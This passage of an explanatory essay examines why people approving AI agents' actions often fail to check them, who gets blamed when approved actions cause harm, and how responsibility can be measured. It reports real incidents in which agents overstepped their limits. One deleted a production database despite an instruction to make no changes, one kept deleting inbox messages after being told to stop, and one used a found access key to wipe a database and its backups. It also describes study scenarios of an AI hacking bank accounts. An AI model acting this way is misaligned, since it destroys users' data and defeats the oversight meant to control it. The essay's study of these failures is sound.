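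People seem to put in less effort mainly when they can see that their partner does good work. Approvers nearly always can, because the agent's proposal is in front of them and most of the earlier ones were fine. But reduced effort under those conditions looks at least as much like learned trust as like a feeling that someone else is responsible for the outcome.

### When reading doesn't pay

An approver might also skip the check for a perfectly good reason. Suppose that one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, that reading catches half of the harmful ones, and that each miss costs eight hours of repairs. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the average saving from reading a prompt is:

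28,800 × 1/2,000 × 1/2 = 7.2 seconds

If reading each prompt took 10 seconds, the engineer would spend about five and a half hours reading 2,000 prompts to save an expected four hours.

The incentive to read shrinks further if someone else bears the loss. If the engineer bears only a quarter of it, reading saves them 1.8 seconds per prompt. They may not consider the customer who goes without insulin needles at all. This isn't quite diffusion of responsibility, because the engineer could fully accept that the deletion was their doing and still lose little from it.

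Another check also makes reading less useful. If a classifier has already blocked 89% of the harmful commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test, the time saved by reading drops from 7.2 seconds to about 0.8. An approver who stopped reading for this reason would look the same as one whose sense of responsibility had diffused.

But the average combines prompts with different risks, and people can check some more carefully than others. Suppose all the harm comes from the one prompt in 20 that deletes or overwrites something. One in 100 of those prompts is then harmful, and reading one saves 144 seconds on average. Many people seem to understand this, since 76.6% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. On these numbers, the engineer could reasonably approve most prompts without reading them,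 but not one that deleted orders from a database.

Someone who does read a prompt still has to decide how suspicious is suspicious enough. Signal detection theory, the source of the terms "sensitivity" and "criterion", gives a rule for this. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are harmful. The evidence for harm is a ratio: how many times more likely the approver would be to see this particular prompt if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. The approver should refuse when:

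evidence for harm > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a needless refusal)/(cost of a miss)

If one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, a needless refusal wastes two minutes and a miss wastes eight hours, the right-hand side is 1,999 × 120/28,800, or about 8.3. An unfamiliar address that turns up five times as often in harmful commands as in harmless ones would therefore not justify a refusal. In Yan's experiment, seven of 18 proposals were overreach. With the same time losses, the threshold there would be below 0.01, so the faintest doubt would justify a refusal. Part of the gap between those supervisors and Anthropic's testers may therefore be a reasonable response to how often each group expected trouble.

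Approvers can also investigate a command before they approve or refuse it. If an address in the command raises the odds of harm fivefold, the expected loss from approving is about 72 seconds, so a 30-second lookup is worthwhile. The engineer could have looked up the address without refusing the command.

The rule also helps separate the explanations, because each one affects a different part of it. Rarity lowers *p*. Diffusion reduces the weight a person gives to a miss, so an engineer who regards half the loss as the agent's fault will demand twice as much evidence before refusing. Fatigue, lost skill and opaque prompts weaken the evidence, because dangerous and harmless commands start to look the same.

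### How to tell diffusion from fatigue

Fatigue should build up over a run of prompts and ease after a rest, whereas diffusion should be present from the first prompt and persist after a break, since the agent shares the task throughout. In Anthropic's test, the fall in detection over a session looks like fatigue or habituation. Detection was also low at the start, which needs another explanation, possibly diffusion. But habituation can set in within three exposures and wears off only partly overnight, so testers who already used coding agents may have arrived with the habit of clicking through prompts. Planting a dangerous command in the first prompt a new user ever sees would help separate diffusion from habituation.

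A more decisive experiment would vary who else could prevent the harm and keep everything else the same. The researchers could tell all participants that one in 50 of the commands reaching them is dangerous, and tell half of them that a classifier has already screened those commands. Both groups would then face the same chance of harm, so neither would have a better reason to skip the check. If the group told about the classifier opened the settings file less often from the first prompt onwards, that would be good evidence of diffusion. If both groups opened it equally often at first and then declined at the same rate, fatigue would be the better explanation.

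The researchers could also promise some people in each group feedback on their own decisions. If the results of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* carry over to AI agents, this should remove the difference between the groups. We would learn less from promising feedback without comparing the groups, because tired people may also try harder when they know someone will look at their results.

No experiment described here has done this with people approving an agent's actions. Yan's comes closest, because in one group a model screened the actions first. That group approved slightly more of the overreach it saw than people who decided on every action, but the two groups saw different sets of prompts. For now, habituation has the strongest direct evidence from real security prompts, and the file-damage reports show that many people never see a prompt or can't learn much from it. The evidence for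 diffusion is good in pairs of human monitors and weaker in people working with a robot. Diffusion may help to explain why approvers catch so little even at the start of a session, but present data can't separate it from habit, trust or a sensible reluctance to spend 10 seconds in order to save seven.

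## Whom do people blame when an approved action does harm?

The engineer may have had understandable reasons for approving the deletion without checking it, such as a deadline or boredom, but the people who judge the outcome didn't experience them. In experiments, people mostly blame whoever visibly broke a rule. When a human and a machine both make mistakes, people tend to blame the human more. Blame looks less one-sided in real incidents with AI agents, where users and journalists often blame the agent or the company behind it.

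### A harmless goal and a criminal method

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked people in the UK and the US to judge a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money. The system decides by itself to hack into bank accounts, and people lose their money. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

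The 50 people in the first study rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI had been better able to foresee the outcome. Each party had its own scale, so a high rating for the AI did not force a lower one for the user, whereas it would have on the slider in Nyilasy's loan studies.

The second study varied how much the user had specified. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, blame for the user rose to 87 and blame for the AI fell to 47. In another version, the AI chose the goal as well as the method, because it wanted money to gain influence. Blame was almost the same as when the AI chose only the method. Participants seemed to care much more about whether the user had asked for the harmful method than about how much else the AI had decided.

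In the third study, the human and the AI swapped roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

| Instruction | Who instructed whom | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make money" | Human instructed AI | 50 | 74 |
| "Make money" | AI instructed human | 26 | 94 |
| "Make money by hacking" | Human instructed AI | 87 | 47 |
| "Make money by hacking" | AI instructed human | 57 | 87 |

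In every position, people blamed a human more than an AI that had done the same thing. The gap was widest for following a criminal order, where people rated the human's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people hold an AI less responsible for carrying out instructions because they see it as less free to depart from them.

The engineer's case falls between two rows of this table. Like the user who only asked for money, the engineer set a harmless goal and left the method to the agent. But the engineer then saw the command and approved it, which is closer to asking for the method. If observers treat approval as an endorsement, the engineer's blame could rise from around 50 towards 87. This is a guess, because none of the stories included an approval step. The agent in the example also made an honest mistake rather than committing a crime, so people might judge both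 the engineer and the agent less harshly.

Another study added the company that developed the AI to the story. In the version with the harmless goal, the company had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants judged that the company caused the loss about as much as the AI that did the hacking. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. The user's ratings fell even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against them.

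In the last study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money dropped from 50 to 28. The researchers think that people divide responsibility among all the parties in a story, which would be diffusion in the observer's judgment. The comparison is loose, though, because it compares new participants with those from the second study, who were about eight years younger on average.

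If the finding holds, blame depends partly on who gets mentioned. When a log records only the user's "accept", the engineer is the only person mentioned. People would probably blame the engineer less if an incident report also named the team that left the production address in a settings file and the developer whose prompt didn't mark it as live, even though the engineer's actions were the same.

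### When both parties went wrong

In Carro and Lagnado's hacking story, participants mostly blamed the AI when it had chosen the crime. In Nyilasy's loan story, observers gave a bank employee a larger share of responsibility when the employee's teammate was an AI system. The two results are compatible because everyone could see what the AI had done in the hacking story, while Nyilasy's observers never learned which teammate had made the mistake.

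*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) describes three studies with 628 people in which visible wrongdoing also mattered most. The stories were about driving, medicine and military decisions, and in each one a human and a machine acted independently. People blamed the party that broke a norm more than the one that followed it, and it made no difference which one was the machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

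By that logic, the engineer's blame depends on whether approving a command unread breaks a norm. A company creates such a norm when it tells its staff to review every command, even if hardly anybody could do so through a full day of prompts. The engineer and the agent would then both be at fault, and each would get less blame than if the other had done nothing wrong. But neither party in Meier's stories was supervising the other, and people may expect more of someone whose job was to catch the mistake.

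Research on cars with shared control suggests that people expect more of the human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents where both the driver and the car had made mistakes. Participants put more of the blame on the driver. The deleted orders also involved mistakes by both human and machine, since the agent picked the wrong database and the engineer approved its action.

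An AI system can also reduce how much responsibility people assign to its user. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people judge a driver whose car contained an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and rated the assistant 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the active assistant.

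When the driver avoided the crash, participants held the driver and the assistant about equally responsible. The assistant therefore got much more credit for a success than blame for a failure, while the driver's rating barely depended on the outcome. Most participants said the assistant was just a tool but still assigned it some responsibility.

In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues described the same warnings but removed the AI label. Participants no longer held the warning system more responsible when it was active. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points, although this drop was not reliable in the researchers' main analysis. The study is therefore better evidence that people assign responsibility to a system called AI than that the label reduces the human's responsibility. The driver in these stories also took the final action, whereas an approver allows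 a machine to take it.

### Punishing someone who had no good option

An approver may have little real power, for example when the only alternative to approving is to abandon the task. Economists have tested whether people still blame someone whose choice could not have prevented the harm.

In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) put people into groups of four with $20 to divide. One player, called the dictator, could split the money equally, choose one of two unfair splits, or hand the decision to a second player, who could pick only between the two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave $9 each to the dictator and the second player, $2 to one of the others and nothing to the last. The losers could then pay $1 to deduct up to $7 from other players.

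Oexl's doctoral thesis gives the average deductions after an unfair split in two versions of the game. In one, the second player picked between the unfair splits, and in the other, the second player only pressed a button that made the computer pick at random.

| Who decided on the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator decided | $2.58 | $0.95 |
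| Second player picked between two unfair splits | $1.92 | $1.72 |
| Dictator decided (random version) | $2.17 | $1.06 |
| Second player pressed the button (random version) | $1.64 | $1.20 |

When the second player had a choice, even one that could not make the result fair, people punished that player nearly twice as much and the dictator about a quarter less. The total punishment hardly changed ($3.53 against $3.64), so blame seems to have shifted from the dictator to the second player. When the second player only pressed a button, the dictator's punishment fell by a similar proportion, but the small rise in the second player's was not statistically significant. Only 32 people could punish in that version, compared with 81 in the other.

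Faas's drone overseers felt less responsible when they had only one action to accept or reject. Oexl and Grossman's results suggest that other people may not see an approver in that position as less responsible. The second players in their study also underestimated how much extra punishment they would get, which suggests that approvers who see their role as a formality may not expect to be blamed.

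The engineer had a better option than these players did, because refusing would have saved the order, and so should attract more blame. But the dictator in the game openly arranged an unfair result, whereas a company that deploys an agent usually intends no harm. Hill (2015) also points out in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* that such games measure blame only indirectly, through reactions to unequal divisions of money.

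*Hiding behind machines*, by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine than to another person. This seems to conflict with Nyilasy's findings, but Nyilasy's observers were judging a mistake, whereas Feier's participants were reacting to someone who had delegated a decision.

### Doctors who overrule the machine

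Radiologists already work with AI systems that give an opinion and leave the decision to a person. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of the two cases, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. The researchers varied what the jurors heard about AI.

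Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI. That share rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. It was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, so agreeing with a mistaken AI protected the radiologist only slightly, if at all.

When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient against the radiologist fell from half to a third if they were told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks that without that information people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

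Evidence that the doctor had checked also reduced blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions of the case. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care after looking at the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after the flag.

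Whether people favour a doctor who followed an AI's advice can depend on what the AI recommended. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. Americans, for example, rated acceptance at 5.5 out of 7 and rejection at 4.7. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice were rated about equally reasonable.

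People may therefore have some sympathy for an approver who lets through a routine-looking command, but none for one who approves something plainly unusual. The radiologist who overruled a correct AI is most like a user who approves a command after an automated reviewer has blocked it, so people will probably judge that user harshly too.

None of these experiments varied whether a person had approved an agent's action, so they can't show how much blame the approval prompt itself adds. A simple test would compare two versions of Carro and Lagnado's story. In one, the AI would make the transfers without asking. In the other, it would first show the user a technical description of them, and the user would click "approve". If participants blamed the user more in the second version even when the description was unreadable, the prompt would be shifting blame to the user without giving them real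 control.

### The moral crumple zone in four accidents

Elish calls that outcome a moral crumple zone. She bases her argument on accidents in which news reports and some official accounts focused on the nearest human.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the recurrent blockage that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote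 that the equipment would have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot shut off and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it resumed whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports mainly described pilots who had lost control of the situation.

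Elish also traces the blame placed on the pilots partly to certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Under those rules, when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. An approval prompt could shift blame to the person who approved the action in much the same way, if a company treats the agent as safe because it asks for approval first.

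Her third case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking was also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

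Elish also gives a counterexample, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25. In the 1980s it gave several patients massive overdoses while the technician's display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and that the technicians had no sign of a problem except patients' complaints of pain. She expects crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident, and where the operator could see some sign of trouble but lacked the information or authority to deal with it.

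An approver fits the second condition well. Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, the engineer could see the address targeted for deletion on the screen. To an outsider reading the log, the engineer seems to have had a fair chance to stop the deletion, even if no one could have recognised the address at a glance.

Elish's cases convincingly show that a person can become a crumple zone, but not how often this happens, since she chose them as illustrations. The operators also made real mistakes, as she acknowledges, so some of the blame was fair. Judging whether someone is a crumple zone requires comparing their blame with their control, and control is hard to measure after an accident.

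### What happened after agents destroyed real data

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Several well-known incidents show who blamed whom.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no changes for now. The agent deleted the production database anyway, without asking for approval. Lemkin publicly blamed the product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, apologised, and promised to separate development databases from production ones. That remedy fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that the agent's access to live data caused the loss.

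Amazon blamed "user error" for an outage that involved its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro change a live system two months earlier. The agent deleted and recreated the system's environment, and one service went down for 13 hours. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that any tool could have caused the same problem.

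Amazon may be right that the permissions were the immediate cause. But after the outage it began requiring a second person's review for access to production systems, which suggests that its procedures were also at fault. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that cleared the tool.

A user may also take the blame voluntarily. Yan recounts a 2026 case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Her request for approval prompts was only an instruction that the model could lose track of or ignore, and no separate software enforced it. She approved none of the deletions, yet she publicly called the episode her own rookie mistake.

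In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the production database of a start-up called PocketOS in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent came across an access key in the company's code and used it to reach the database. The agent also deleted the backups. The founder publicly blamed both Cursor and the company that hosted the data.

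At least one report of the PocketOS case, Mallett's (2026) *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrongly described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic". Anthropic supplied the underlying model, Claude, but a different company made Cursor. Carro and Lagnado's participants put somewhat more blame on the part of an AI system that acted than on the language model that planned (79 against 70), but people can make that distinction only if they know that two companies are involved.

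The closest real case to the deleted orders happened in July 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent told the developer (in translation), "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups restored only part of the data. Despite this confession, Antipov presented the episode as a lesson for the developer about the consequences of giving an agent unlimited rights.

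Press coverage in the autumn often blamed the agent. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* said that Claude Code had allegedly destroyed a developer's work, and warned users not to let programs run commands on their machines. In October, Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* added that the agent had access to the production server. The word "unsupervised" also hints at a failure by whoever left the agent alone, rather than by someone who had approved the deletion.

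Human review sometimes works. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026, a software maintainer refused a malicious change.

### Do the incidents bear out the crumple-zone claim?

In public, people have mostly blamed companies or the agent rather than the person who approved the action. Lemkin and the founder of PocketOS blamed companies, Replit accepted fault, and several headlines named the agent. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), an overview for business leaders, advised firms to limit what agents can do and to prepare for recovery, which makes prevention the deployer's job. Amazon's response comes closest to Elish's pattern, because the company protected its tool's reputation by blaming the person who used it.

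Much of the difference comes from who is speaking. A customer who has lost data has a strong incentive to blame the supplier, and a supplier who wants to keep customers may apologise. In the Amazon case, the same company built the tool, deployed it and employed the engineer, so no outside customer had the direct knowledge to contradict its account.

Tech Policy Press' *Assigning responsibility when AI discriminates against job applicants* argues that institutions can blame the human who signed off or say that the system acted alone, whichever suits them, and calls these "two settings on one switch". This theory fits the mixture of explanations here better than the idea that blame always falls on the nearest human, but it is hard to refute because almost any explanation a company gives would fit it. Testing it would require comparing the explanations a company gives for similar failures when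 its interests differ.

These incidents are also a poor test of what happens to approvers, because in the best-documented ones nobody had approved the destructive command at a prompt. Somebody had given the agent access earlier or had relied on an instruction that nothing enforced. Better cases would be the 31 reports collected by Zhong and colleagues in which a person did get a prompt, but it didn't show the effect on their files. A researcher could check how many of those people blamed themselves and how many were blamed by others.

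People also choose which incidents to publicise. A developer who feels wronged by a product will post about it, but one who clicked "approve" on the command that did the harm may prefer to keep quiet. A company that disciplines an employee has little reason to announce it. Crumple zones could therefore be common inside organisations but rarely reported.

### Answering for a decision the machine made

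For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They found what they call an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers still have to answer for outcomes although the power to decide has moved partly or wholly to the AI.

The asymmetry was clearest for the five who worked in finance. Automated systems approved or refused loans, and these workers had to explain the result to the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Another could only apologize when one of two very similar applicants got a loan and the other didn't. Two branch managers had seen the system refuse people whose bankruptcies followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought these circumstances should count, but the system gave them few ways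 to record an exception.

The six healthcare workers, by contrast, used systems that suggested diagnoses or flagged parts of a scan, while doctors made the final decision and were responsible for it. They wanted to know when the system's advice was likely to be wrong, and did not complain of taking the blame for its choices. One radiologist wanted a warning when a scan differed from the system's training data.

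Formally, an approver has the final say, as the doctors did. But the role may feel more like the finance job if the prompt gives the person too little information to judge the action and the log still records the decision as theirs. Lee and colleagues similarly write that someone who looks like an approver may have quite different needs, depending on whether they must justify the result or absorb its consequences.

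The study has clear limits as evidence about blame. The finance workers had to explain decisions to unhappy customers, but that isn't the same as being held at fault. Lee and colleagues do not report that any of them lost a job or was reprimanded over a decision the system had made. Each type of system was also used in a different profession, which may explain some of the contrast between the doctors and the bankers. None of the 16 people studied was answering approval prompts from an AI agent.

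Other fieldwork suggests that the finance workers' experience is not unusual. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) draws on several years of research in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. It describes employees who must defend AI decisions that they did not make and often do not fully understand. These employees rarely pass on the AI's output unchanged.

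Current management advice could put more people in this position. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, discusses recommendations that MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group published in September 2026, including naming a human who is accountable for every decision and sharing responsibility among the developers, the deploying company and the people who defined the agent's task. The post argues that a company can name someone far more easily than it can arrange the sharing, and that courts, regulators and newspapers will look for the name first.

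The five management workers in the study by Lee and colleagues also described pressure to follow the output of systems that assigned shifts, allocated resources or recommended job candidates. Everyone expected staff to follow it, and they had to explain themselves only when they didn't. A recruiting director said that once the system had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The mock jurors judged similarly when they faulted radiologists for overruling a correct AI. An approver who expects to have to defend a refusal has a reason to click "approve" even when something about the command looks wrong.

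## How much responsibility does an approver deserve?

Jurors, colleagues and journalists can all blame the wrong person, so their verdicts don't settle what an approver deserves. Philosophers usually consider a person morally responsible for an action only if the person acted freely enough (the control condition) and knew enough about what they were doing (the epistemic condition).

The engineer who approved the deletion meets the control condition fairly easily, because nobody forced the engineer to approve it and clicking "no" would have saved the customer's order.

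Knowledge is harder to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses four things a person may need to be aware of: what they are doing, what makes it wrong, what it may lead to, and what they could do instead. In its example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he isn't directly to blame, because he didn't know he was starting a treadmill. Similarly, the engineer knew they were deleting old orders but not that the orders were real.

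Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. On a strict view, the engineer must have realised that a customer might miss a delivery. On a looser view, the engineer need only have realised that somebody might be harmed, and most engineers know that deleting data from the wrong database might harm somebody.

They also disagree about whether the person must have the relevant fact in mind at the time. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy. The engineer may likewise have known that settings files sometimes point to production databases, but not thought of it.

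### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causal responsibility into a number. If a party's action was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is:

1/(1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party alone. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before a given voter's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. A party that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

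The same rule covers different ways of approving the deletion:

| What the command needs in order to run | What happened | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposal and the engineer's approval | The engineer approved | Agent 1, engineer 1 |
| The agent's proposal and approval from either of two engineers | Both approved | Agent 1, each engineer 1/2 |
| The agent's proposal, an automated reviewer's approval and the engineer's approval | Both approved | Agent 1, reviewer 1, engineer 1 |

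The degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. If an automated reviewer must also approve the deletion, the engineer's degree stays at 1, because the engineer could still have stopped it alone. The engineer's degree falls only if the same harm could have happened another way, such as through a second engineer whose "yes" would have been enough.

Darley and Latané's bystanders were in the same position as the engineer with the reviewer. When five people hear a seizure and nobody fetches help, each has a degree of 1, since any one of them could have fetched it. This measure doesn't divide the responsibility among them, though they may feel that they share it five ways. Credit, however, is divided. If the reviewer and the engineer both judge the deletion and refuse it, each has a degree of only 1/2 for saving the order, because the other's refusal would have been enough.

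The result can depend on how one models the events. Suppose the first engineer's approval runs the command at once and the second engineer's arrives too late. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have hit it. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if the model allows for Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if it rules this out because his aim is perfect.

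A degree of 1 also doesn't make the agent morally responsible or blameworthy for the deletion, even though the agent is fully a cause of it. Faas and colleagues point out that most philosophical accounts reserve moral agency for humans with certain capacities.

### From cause to blame

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Because none of them knew who had the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

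Suppose the engineer thought there was a 1% chance that the address belonged to the production database. If it did, approving would make them fully a cause of the loss. If it didn't, no customer would lose anything. The degree of blame is then:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

The engineer is fully a cause of the lost order and, on this measure, hardly to blame for it.

That calculation uses what the engineer actually believed. Chockler and Halpern also consider what a person ought to have believed. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor actually believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high based on what the doctor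 would then have believed.

If the engineer had looked up the address in the company's list of servers, the 1% risk would have become a near certainty, and the degree of blame for approving anyway would have been close to 1. The engineer's blame therefore depends almost entirely on whether they should have looked. A 1% risk of losing eight hours to repairs easily justifies a 30-second lookup, even before counting the harm to the customer, so they should have. But if the company had no list, or had let it go out of date, looking would have changed nothing and the blame would stay near 0.01.

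The number doesn't measure how badly someone behaved. A person who knowingly takes a 1% risk with a stranger's life to save a few seconds also gets 0.01, though most people would call that reckless. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, but accept that moral judgments need both.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) take into account what each party should have known. They consider systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and asks a person when it is not. If the system asks and the person makes a mistake that they would also have made working alone, the person is responsible. If the system doesn't ask, the AI and whoever designed the rule for when to ask are responsible, even if a person would have made the same mistake. By this reasoning, if an automated reviewer lets a harmful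 command through, much of the responsibility would fall on the reviewer's designer.

The framework fits the engineer less well, because it assumes that people decide the same way when a machine asks for their approval as when they work alone. The engineer might have typed the correct address without help and approved the wrong one only because the prompt described the orders as test orders. Under the definitions, this mistake would be attributed to the AI and the designer, on the grounds that asking a person would have prevented it. But the engineer was asked, and the wording of the prompt contributed to the mistake.

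### How much did the person add?

An approver who always follows a machine's advice is a cause of each result but adds little of their own. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure that contribution with information theory. They think that counting changes has limited value for designing systems, because it applies to one known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over many uncertain future ones. Their measure is:

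human responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the outcome, such as whether a command runs, *Y* is everything the automation has signalled, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The denominator is how uncertain the outcome is to someone who knows nothing about the case. The numerator is how uncertain it remains once they know the automation's signals, and this remaining uncertainty must come from the human.

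Suppose a screening model marks half of all commands "safe" and half "risky", and the engineer approves 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the risky ones. The engineer approves half of the commands overall, so without the marks the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. With the marks, the remaining uncertainty is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The engineer's share is therefore 47%. It would be 0 if the engineer always followed the marks and 100% if they ignored them.

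Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility for an ideally rational person who wants the same results as the system's designers. When the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart, the person's share falls below 20%, even though they always have the final say. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

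An engineer who always follows the marks has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and 0 on Douer and Meyer's. Both can be right, because the engineer could have stopped this deletion, but anyone who knew the marks could have predicted every answer the engineer gave across many commands.

The information measure gives a share of 100% to someone who refuses commands at random, without looking at the marks or the commands, because the automation's signals don't help predict that person's answers. A high share therefore shows that a person's answers are independent of the machine, but not whether those answers are good. The measure is undefined for someone who approves everything, because the outcome is never uncertain and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

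### Predicted, measured and felt

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how closely people match these predictions. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, with a red or green square showing a classification system's verdict. The researchers varied how well the students could tell the items apart and how accurate the system was. They then calculated each student's share of the responsibility from their choices and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

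| Student's ability | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The main exception to the predictions was students with low ability and an accurate system. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but they trusted their own judgment so much that they would have made better decisions by following the system every time. A second experiment, with 30 students, found the same pattern, with a predicted share of responsibility of 12% and a measured share of 43%. It also included an equally capable system that was set to raise far more false alarms than the students' interests called for. Students relied on this system much less, and their measured share rose to 85%.

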